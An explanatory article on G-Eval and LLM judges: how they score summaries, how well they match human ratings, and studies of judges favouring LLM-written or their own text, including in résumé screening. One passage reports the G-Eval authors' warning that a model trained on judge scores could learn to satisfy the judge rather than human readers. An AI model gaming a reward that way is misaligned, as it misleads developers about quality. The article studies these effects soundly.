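# G-Eval and the preference of LLM judges for LLM-written text

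## How G-Eval scores a text and how well its scores match human ratings

G-Eval is a method for grading machine-written text with a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *G-EVAL* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-4 as their main grader. On a widely used collection of news summaries, GPT-4's scores followed human ratings more closely than those of any earlier automatic metric in their comparison. GPT-4 also scored summaries by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, higher on average than summaries by human writers, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones.

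An LLM judge is an LLM that grades text. It may grade one text on a scale (pointwise scoring), as G-Eval does, or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison). Companies use LLM judges to check the quality of software that drafts or summarises documents, and AI developers use the resulting judgments to train new models.

### Word overlap and human ratings

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly graded summaries and translations by word overlap. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words or short word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 60% of recent papers on text generation relied only on ROUGE or BLEU, a similar metric for translation.

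Having people write references for every new task is expensive. A good paraphrase also scores badly because its words differ from those of the reference, while a false summary can score well because swapping one name for another hardly changes the word overlap with the reference. For example, one system's summary of a football story said that Paul Merson came on with seven minutes left in a match, but the substitute was Andros Townsend, and Merson was the pundit in the story.

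To find out how far a metric deserves trust, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same texts, a procedure they call meta-evaluation. For summaries the standard collection is SummEval, which contains the Merson summary and 1,599 others: 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, describe how it came about. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

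- coherence: the sentences build on one another;
- consistency: the article supports every claim;
- fluency: the individual sentences are well formed;
- relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

The human ratings are noisy. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was only 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 after a second round of corrections. The crowd workers gave similar scores on all four criteria, while the experts' scores differed by criterion. All 1,600 summaries come from systems older than today's LLMs and none from a human writer, so a judge's agreement with SummEval's raters doesn't show how it would score human writing compared with LLM writing.

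Liu and colleagues measured agreement mainly by Spearman correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose that human raters and a judge rank four summaries alike except that the judge swaps the middle two. Two of the differences are then 1 and the others 0, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. With SummEval, researchers usually compute the correlation among the 16 summaries of each article and average over the articles. Only the order counts. A judge that scored every summary exactly one point too high would still reach a perfect 1.

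### From prompt to score

A G-Eval prompt starts with the task and one criterion, and each of the four criteria has its own prompt. For coherence, Liu and colleagues tell the model that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate only its coherence, from 1 to 5. They define coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and add that a summary should build from sentence to sentence rather than be a heap of related information.

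Liu and colleagues then append the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model write what follows. For coherence, the model produced three steps: read the article and identify its main topic and key points; check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order; and assign a score from 1 to 5. They call this "auto chain-of-thought", after the practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers. The name is a little misleading, because the steps are general instructions, the same for every summary, and the model never writes out any reasoning about the particular text it is scoring.

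The article, the summary and a short form come after the steps. The form is headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and contains the name of the criterion and a blank for the number. GPTScore, an earlier LLM-based metric, instead used the probability that a model assigned to the text itself as a measure of the text's quality.

A single number from the form turned out to be a crude measure. On a 1–5 scale one digit, often 3, dominated the answers, and the models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. Liu and colleagues' remedy was to weight each possible score by the probability that the model gives it:

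score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ,

where the sᵢ are the scores on the scale and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each. GPT-4 did not report token probabilities at the time, so they sampled its answer 20 times and used the share of each score as the estimate.

In an invented example, the 20 samples for one summary are one 2, eleven 3s and eight 4s, which gives a score of (2 + 33 + 32)/20 = 3.35. The samples for another summary are one 2, fourteen 3s and five 4s, which gives (2 + 42 + 20)/20 = 3.20. The most common answer is 3 in both cases, and a single answer would probably have left the two summaries tied. With 20 samples, the scale has 81 possible values instead of five. The extra precision is partly an illusion because each score has a standard error of about 0.12, so a new set of samples could well put the second summary ahead.

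### The published correlations

The table below gives the main Spearman correlations that Liu and colleagues published for SummEval. UniEval, the strongest earlier metric, is a much smaller neural model that grades a text by answering questions about it. The last column is the mean across the four criteria.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average | Mean of the four |
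|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| – without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| – without probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| – bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

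Later papers quote 0.514 as the average correlation between G-Eval's GPT-4 scores and human ratings, compared with 0.474 for UniEval and 0.165 for ROUGE-L. However, the four correlations published for GPT-4 average 0.536. An earlier version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, from May 2023, also reports 0.514, but its fluency correlation is 0.455, which makes the average 0.523.

The mismatch has little effect on the comparison with ROUGE-L or on the gain from the generated steps, which is about 0.015 either way. It matters more for the bottom row, where GPT-4 was asked only for a score from 1 to 5, with no task description, criteria or steps. This bare prompt beats UniEval by the published average but falls just short by the mean of its four correlations. By that mean, most of G-Eval's lead over UniEval comes from telling the model what to look for, and relatively little comes from the two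 new parts, the generated steps and the weighting.

The weighting even lowered the result on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way tau handles ties. Tau compares items pair by pair, and tied pairs count neither for nor against a metric. This inflates the result for a metric that returns whole numbers, because it produces more ties.

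G-Eval with GPT-4 also led on Topical-Chat, a set of rated dialogue replies (0.588 against UniEval's 0.417), and on QAGS, a test of whether summaries stay true to their source (0.611 against 0.575). With GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Eval did about as well on Topical-Chat as it did with GPT-4, but much worse on SummEval, where it reached only 0.401, below UniEval.

### Reruns of the method

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested which components of G-Eval helped. Their judge was ChatGPT, a cheaper model than GPT-4, and they report Pearson correlations with human ratings, which measure how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores. The generated steps raised the correlation on three SummEval criteria (from 0.344 to 0.450 on coherence) and lowered it on fluency, from 0.361 to 0.319. All four differences were statistically significant.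 On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation on the fourth. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often only paraphrase the criterion already in the prompt.

The instruction to return only a score lowered the correlation with human ratings more. When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT to analyse the summary before rating it, the correlation on coherence rose to 0.635, against 0.450 for G-Eval's own format. Asking for the rating first and an explanation afterwards gave 0.557, which is surprising because the model cannot draw on an explanation it has not yet written. They suggest that asking for reasons pushes the model towards ratings that are easier to justify, but they did not test this directly. The correlations for explained ratings were also less sensitive to changes in the setup. At a lower sampling temperature, which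 makes a model's answers less varied, the coherence correlation of the analyse-first prompt fell from 0.635 to 0.589, while G-Eval's fell from 0.450 to 0.356.

Chiang and Lee also tried to reproduce the published GPT-4 correlations from the code and GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released, but got different numbers. The Kendall correlations they list for GPT-4 are within 0.024 of those in the final version of the G-Eval paper, but their fluency figure is 0.079 higher than the one in the May 2023 version. They found a more serious fault in the released fluency prompt, which has its own criteria and a scale from 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's raters used a scale from 1 to 5.

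Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran G-Eval with two models that anyone can download, and fluency was again the weak point. Google's Gemma-3-27B reached Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.55 on coherence, 0.62 on consistency and 0.52 on relevance. On fluency it reached -0.01, so its ranking had almost no relation to that of the human raters. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, with more than twice as many parameters, did worse on every criterion, with 0.38 on coherence, 0.47 on consistency, 0.48 on relevance and -0.07 on fluency. UniEval reached 0.34 on fluency in the same setup, so a metric can match the human fluency ratings at least partly. Grading the whole set for coherence took Gemma 80 minutes on one graphics processor, while ROUGE took 11 seconds.

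The faulty scale in the released prompt cannot fully explain the poor agreement on fluency. Haldar and colleagues wrote a new five-level rubric around SummEval's own definition of fluency, kept G-Eval's form and weighting, and tested the same Gemma model along with a newer and smaller Qwen model. On fluency, Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the experts was -0.42 for Gemma 3 and -0.11 for Qwen 3.5, where a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. On the other three criteria, both judges scored between 0.48 and 0.64. SummEval's crowd workers, who had no training, also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of -0.39. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the judges may have disagreed with the experts because the rubric penalises formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. A judge that applies the rubric literally would mark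 down nearly every summary, including those the experts found perfectly fluent.

They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, recorded just before the models gave their scores. The classifiers' agreement with the experts on fluency reached as high as 0.60. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from expert ratings, but applying the same training to the judges' own output closed only part of the gap. So the models' activations contained usable information about fluency that their scores did not reflect.

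### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Other recent judges' fluency scores correlate positively with human ratings, though fluency tends to be their weakest criterion. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small open models as judges, Microsoft's Phi-4 reached Spearman correlations of 0.619 on coherence, 0.555 on consistency, 0.423 on fluency and 0.482 on relevance. The mean of these is 0.520, close to what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. Among the seven other judges in the comparison, the lowest correlation on fluency was 0.242.

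The best figures for a frontier model come from Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, who ran G-Eval's prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reached a correlation of 0.721 with expert ratings on SummEval. With Jev, a model that directly returns probabilities over score levels, they reached 0.701. Neither figure is comparable with 0.514, because Yamamoto and Kuroki correlated the judge's combined score with the average of the four expert ratings of each summary, and averaging removes some of the raters' noise. They also could not rule out that the benchmark was in the models' training data.

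In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached 0.693 when asked for one overall score without G-Eval's separate criteria, so the method now adds little to a plain question on news summaries. It added much more on HANNA, a collection of short stories with human ratings, where G-Eval reached 0.587 and the plain question 0.462. The G-Eval prompts for HANNA contain the six criteria the human raters used, and people's idea of a good story is probably harder to guess than their idea of a good summary.

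The same judge and method reached 0.721 on summaries but 0.587 on stories, and other studies have also found that agreement with humans varies by task. Haldar and colleagues cite JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2025), which compared LLM judges with human annotators on 20 language tasks, as evidence that agreement varies sharply by task and criterion. Yamamoto and Kuroki used Jev, without G-Eval's prompts, to order pairs of answers. Its order matched the human one in 84% of pairs on Topical-Chat and 74% on a set of answers rated for helpfulness. A good correlation on SummEval is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on other kinds of text.

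Small changes to the prompt can matter too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges G-Eval prompts with a few typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of the texts from the behaviour of the judge. On SummEval, GPT-4o stayed within their stability limit on three criteria but exceeded it on coherence, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded it ninefold on consistency. None of the seven judges was stable on every criterion.

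Correlations also don't show whether one rater scores consistently higher than another, and in practice decisions often depend on the score itself. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, note that companies tend to set thresholds, such as a coherence score of at least 4 before a feature may ship. They gave G-Eval's prompts, without the generated steps, to Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. When a judge graded the same SummEval summary twice, its two scores differed by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. Scores from two different judges differed by more than 0.6 points on average, enough for a summary to pass with one model and fail with another.

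## GPT-4 scored LLM summaries above human-written ones

Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4, as a judge, favours LLM-written text over good human writing. They used data from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in which people compared LLM summaries with human-written ones.

Zhang and colleagues had commissioned new summaries because the human-written ones in the standard news datasets are poor. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites as summaries, and XSum uses the bold sentence at the top of each BBC article. Crowd workers rated both below the output of most systems in the study. For the new set, six freelance writers summarised 100 news articles in about 50 words each. The OpenAI model that produced the LLM summaries kept exceeding its word limit, so Zhang and colleagues asked it for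 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words, and the writers' averaged 53.

Liu and colleagues identify this model as GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), but Zhang and colleagues list it as "InstructGPT davinci v2", a name for the older text-davinci-002. Both versions belong to the GPT-3.5 family, so the mix-up hardly affects the argument.

Six annotators then compared the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which were human-written, and overall they liked the two sources about equally. Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs into three groups by human preference (human summary better, LLM summary better, equally good) and had GPT-4 score every summary. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score in all three groups, even where people preferred the human-written ones.

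GPT-4's scores followed human preferences to some extent. The human-written summaries scored higher on average when people preferred them than when people preferred GPT-3.5's.

### The size of the gap and the human yardstick

Liu and colleagues published the averages only as a bar chart with an axis from 3.75 to 4.0. Human and GPT-3.5 summaries therefore differed by at most a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in any group, though a difference that size would fill the chart's full height. They write that GPT-4 "always" scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher, but the chart shows only group averages, and GPT-4 may well have favoured the human summary in many individual pairs.

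The G-Eval paper reports no exact averages, group sizes or significance test. If the 100 pairs were split evenly, each group had about 33. If the score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference in a group would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance.

The human preferences are also an unreliable standard. For overall preference, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07, so the annotators disagreed 93% as much as they would have by choosing at random. They agreed more about which summary contained more facts, with an alpha of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found that each annotator had a stable preference for one source or the other, which suggests that the disagreement came more from differences in taste than from carelessness. Six other annotators might have put many of the pairs in different groups. Liu and colleagues also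 don't explain how they combined the six votes on each pair into one verdict.

Noisy groups could explain why GPT-4 still scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher where people preferred the human-written ones, but not why it scored them higher in all three groups, since the annotators had no overall preference for them. Some of the lead may reflect real strengths. In a separate check by Zhang and colleagues, crowd workers rated the GPT-3.5 summaries higher than the writers' on relevance (4.40 against 4.26) and slightly higher on faithfulness to the article, but lower on coherence (4.26 against 4.39). These differences are similar in size to the gap in GPT-4's scores, and Liu and colleagues do not say which criteria they averaged.

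GPT-3.5 also copied longer passages from the article than the writers did, with an average length of 12 words compared with two. A judge that checks a summary against the article might reward copied wording as accurate, though neither study tested this.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, as the low alpha indicates. The second is that a model may apply the same criteria when it writes and when it judges, which would lead GPT-4 to score the kind of summary a GPT model tends to write highly. Shared criteria would explain why GPT-4's disagreement with people favoured the LLM, whereas difficulty alone would produce disagreement in both directions. The experiment did not test for shared criteria.

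GPT-4 judged summaries written by GPT-3.5, so the result is not self-preference in the strict sense either. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the better judge, and they assumed that the two models write in similar ways. They call the experiment preliminary.

They also warn against using such scores as a reward in training, because the model could learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of human readers'. If the judge already favours the way LLMs write, training would strengthen that style in the model. They call this "self-reinforcement".

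### Stories, product descriptions and résumés

Some LLM judges in 2023 favoured human-written text. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had LLMs and three English teachers rate 200 human-written stories from Reddit and 200 stories by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The teachers rated the human stories higher on grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. So did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, both by statistically significant margins. Two weaker judges, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference.

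Averaged over the four criteria, the human stories scored higher than GPT-2's by 0.87 points in the teachers' ratings, 1.01 in ChatGPT's and only 0.24 in text-davinci-003's. Text-davinci-003's scores varied little from story to story in general, so the small gap does not necessarily mean that it was lenient towards GPT-2. The experiment shows that a capable judge can recognise bad machine writing. Because the human stories were so much better than GPT-2's, it is a poor test of how judges score human and LLM texts of about equal quality, as in the G-Eval comparison.

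In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) aimed to compare more closely matched texts. They had five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between a human-written and an LLM-written description of the same item. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list. For the papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new one of about the same length. For the films, it received only the title and year and wrote a plot summary from what it had learned in training. The LLMs making the choices saw each pair in both orders, to limit position bias (a tendency to choose by the order of the texts).

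An LLM may write a better description than a person does, so a high share of choices for the LLM's version does not by itself show bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing who or what had written the text. They treat the share of human choices that went to the LLM's version as a rough upper limit on what better writing can explain. The table shows how often people and LLMs chose the LLM's version.

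| Item | Writer | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

LLM choosers picked GPT-4's abstracts 28 points more often than an even split, but only 17 points more often than human choosers did. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the gap between LLM and human choosers was 53 points, by far the largest for any text by that model. For GPT-3.5's film descriptions, there was practically no gap. The preference for LLM-written text therefore depended heavily on the kind of text and on which model wrote it.

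The human baseline is the weakest part of the study. Each dataset had only six human assistants, who were not real shoppers or researchers looking for papers. People may also miss or undervalue qualities that make a text better. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and note that the LLMs may have been reacting partly to signs of a writer's social background rather than to human writing as such.

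Such a preference could harm job applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés people wrote before LLMs were in wide use. Nine LLMs each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model was then given only its own summary and the human-written one, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

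Xu and colleagues measure bias as the share of times a model chooses its own summary minus the share of times it chooses the human one. In the June 2026 version of their paper, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% after adjusting for text quality. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. The bias was much weaker in two of the small models (28% and 12%) and absent in the smallest.

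They tried to rule out differences in quality in several ways. They asked the models for summaries of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human ones. They used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They also recruited 18 people to compare 30 pairs each. Half of them compared human summaries with those by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3. All three models tended to choose their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better.

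The regression cannot capture everything that makes a summary useful. In the paper's sample, the human summary describes the applicant's attitude and the kind of job wanted, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and several past jobs. A judge shown only the summaries has good reason to pick the one with more qualifications. Xu and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second test, in which the models polished the human summary but had to keep its content. The bias was generally smaller, but most models still preferred their own revision.

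The results were mixed when LLMs compared their own summaries with those of other LLMs. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3's bias towards itself was only 12% against GPT-4o and 16% against Llama 3.3. Despite the paper's title, much of the bias it measured therefore looks like a preference for LLM-written text in general.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates, each with a human and an LLM version of the summary, and the judge picked four of the ten summaries. The LLM versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. No employer took part, and real applicants do not compete against rewritten versions of their own summaries, so the figures are at best a rough guide to the effect on hiring.

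Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. A majority vote with two small models brought GPT-4o's bias down to 30%. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would still halve the bias, to 41%, so much of the improvement may come from adding votes that have little to do with who wrote the text or how good it is.

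### Summaries again, with newer judges

Two studies from 2026 tested judges on summaries again and got opposite results. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small judges, most of them open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compare human and LLM summaries of 562 articles. They counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the summaries. All nine judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest chose the LLM summary more often when the two summaries had fewer words in common.

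That pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a judge has little basis for choosing between two summaries with nearly the same wording. Fang and colleagues also did not collect human preferences. About half of their human-written summaries were CNN/DailyMail highlights, which Zhang and colleagues' crowd workers had rated below most LLM summaries, so human readers might have made many of the same choices.

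The study with stronger judges, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026, a different team from G-Eval's), compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The texts ranged from Chinese fiction and EU law to science news and recorded talks. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. When the same five models acted as judges, they ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of cases, so they favoured human writing at least as much as people did.

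Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues excluded each model's evaluation of its own summaries, so the main result cannot show self-preference. The result also did not show a general preference for LLM-written text, which it could have done because the other four judges were LLMs.

Both people and LLM judges rated the human summaries higher for information and faithfulness to the source. On coherence, people rated GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers, and the judges rated several models level with the human writers or slightly above them on coherence and conciseness. This difference between criteria may help reconcile the result with G-Eval's. A 50-word summary of a news story leaves little room for one writer to include much more than another, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators found the human summaries more informative only 51% of the time. When two summaries contain about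 the same information, a judge's stylistic preferences affect the score more.

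## Whether judges favour their own text

A judge that favours certain styles may well favour its own writing most. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants. Researchers proposed two explanations in 2024. A judge may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason, or it may favour any text that looks familiar, as its own text usually does. Only the second explanation would also explain why GPT-4 gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's summaries in the G-Eval experiment.

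### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the first explanation on news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, each summarised 1,000 articles from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a human writer. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to choose the one it had written. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

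Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. GPT-4's preference may have been partly deserved, since human annotators preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. However, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than the annotators did.

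GPT-4 could recognise its own text only when it had a second text to compare it with. When it saw one summary at a time, it estimated about a 4% chance that it had written its own summaries and a 20% chance that it had written Llama 2's.

To find out whether recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a narrow task). After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly in proportion to recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of two summaries, showed the same relationship.

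Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence for a causal link. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the two fine-tuned models were poor judges to begin with. When the order of the summaries changed, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%. The correlation could also arise if a model answered the question about authorship by picking the summary it preferred. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not improved the models' summaries, but that does not rule out this possibility.

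They also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

### Familiarity

The second explanation relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

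perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing tokens it considered likely.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first measured how strongly eight LLMs favoured their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Their bias score is

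bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one).

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or another model's. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.4%). Its bias score was therefore 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also had clearly positive scores. The other five scores were close to zero, and three of those were slightly negative.

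Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six models in this test favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. These four showed about the same preference whether or not they had written one of the answers. Newer Llama models, which judged only other models' answers, showed a similar preference.

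Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of this test because they could not obtain perplexities for them, so they did not test their explanation on the model with the strongest bias. They also did not vary an answer's perplexity while keeping its content the same, so the judges may have been reacting to something else that familiar answers have in common, such as a conventional layout.

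### A control for hard cases

A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or because the case is so hard that its vote is close to a guess. Comparing the judge with human voters only partly solves this problem. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and that people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. They will then prefer the other model's answer in 140 pairs, including 95 in which GPT-4's answer is better. A perfect judge would agree with people in 45 of these 140 pairs (32%) and in 855 of the other 860 (99%). Its bias score would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's, even though it is unbiased. These numbers are invented, but people prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of the pairs in this example, close to the 88% in the real data.

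Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for hard cases. They selected pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer by another source, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one by a third model that was also worse than the same reference, and had the judge vote again. They measure self-preference by the difference

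Δ = s(own answer, reference) − s(substitute, reference),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. A judge that is simply bad at hard cases should vote for both inferior answers about equally often, which makes Δ roughly zero. If it favours its own text, Δ is positive.

GPT-4 had 59 such cases among the CNN/DailyMail summaries, and in these it was more likely to choose an inferior summary when another model had written it. On average it gave its own inferior summary 49.2% of the vote and the substitutes about 67%, a difference of -17.8 points. The 49.2% alone would look like strong self-preference, because a perfect judge would give an inferior summary 0%.

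The table shows this result next to others from the same study. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MATH-500 is a set of maths problems, and AlpacaEval is a collection of everyday requests.

| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for substitute | Difference (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | -17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | -22.8 | 104 |
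| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | -4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the control. With this control, about half the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The 10.4% is an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so individual judges can still have a large bias. Several of the larger Qwen and Llama models still clearly favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU.

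The control works best where answers are right or wrong. For the news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which summary was better, after tuning its prompt on a small set checked by humans. A summary counted as inferior if it lost to the reference by any margin. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4. They may have been better summaries, which could explain why GPT-4 voted for them more often. The result is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own summaries, though it is good evidence that a 49.2% vote does not prove self-preference.

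### Matched answers and hidden authors

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 points apart. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, and its choice counted as a vote for itself only if it picked its own answer both when that answer came first and when it came second.

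Some judges change their choice more often than others when the order of the two answers is swapped, so they pick the same answer twice less often. Yang and colleagues therefore took the rate at which each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of -22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three showed no significant bias. The average bias over the 20 models was less than 2 points.

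The matching was rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for counting two answers as equal. In a check on cases chosen to be difficult, three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues also did not compare a judge's preference for its own answers with other judges' preference for the same answers. If most judges would also have picked LongCat's answers, part of LongCat's apparent bias would reflect a shared preference or a real difference in quality.

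Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether three recent judges favoured texts from their own model families. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 texts from 30 briefs, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored all of them from 0 to 10. Popov used each judge's general strictness and the other two judges' scores to estimate what it should have given its own family's texts. Gemini scored its family's texts 0.55 points above this estimate and GPT 0.34 points above, while Claude scored its family's 0.28 points below. Gemini's difference was positive for all 30 briefs and GPT's for 29, while Claude's was negative for 25. With only two other judges for comparison, though, the estimates depend heavily on those judges' preferences.

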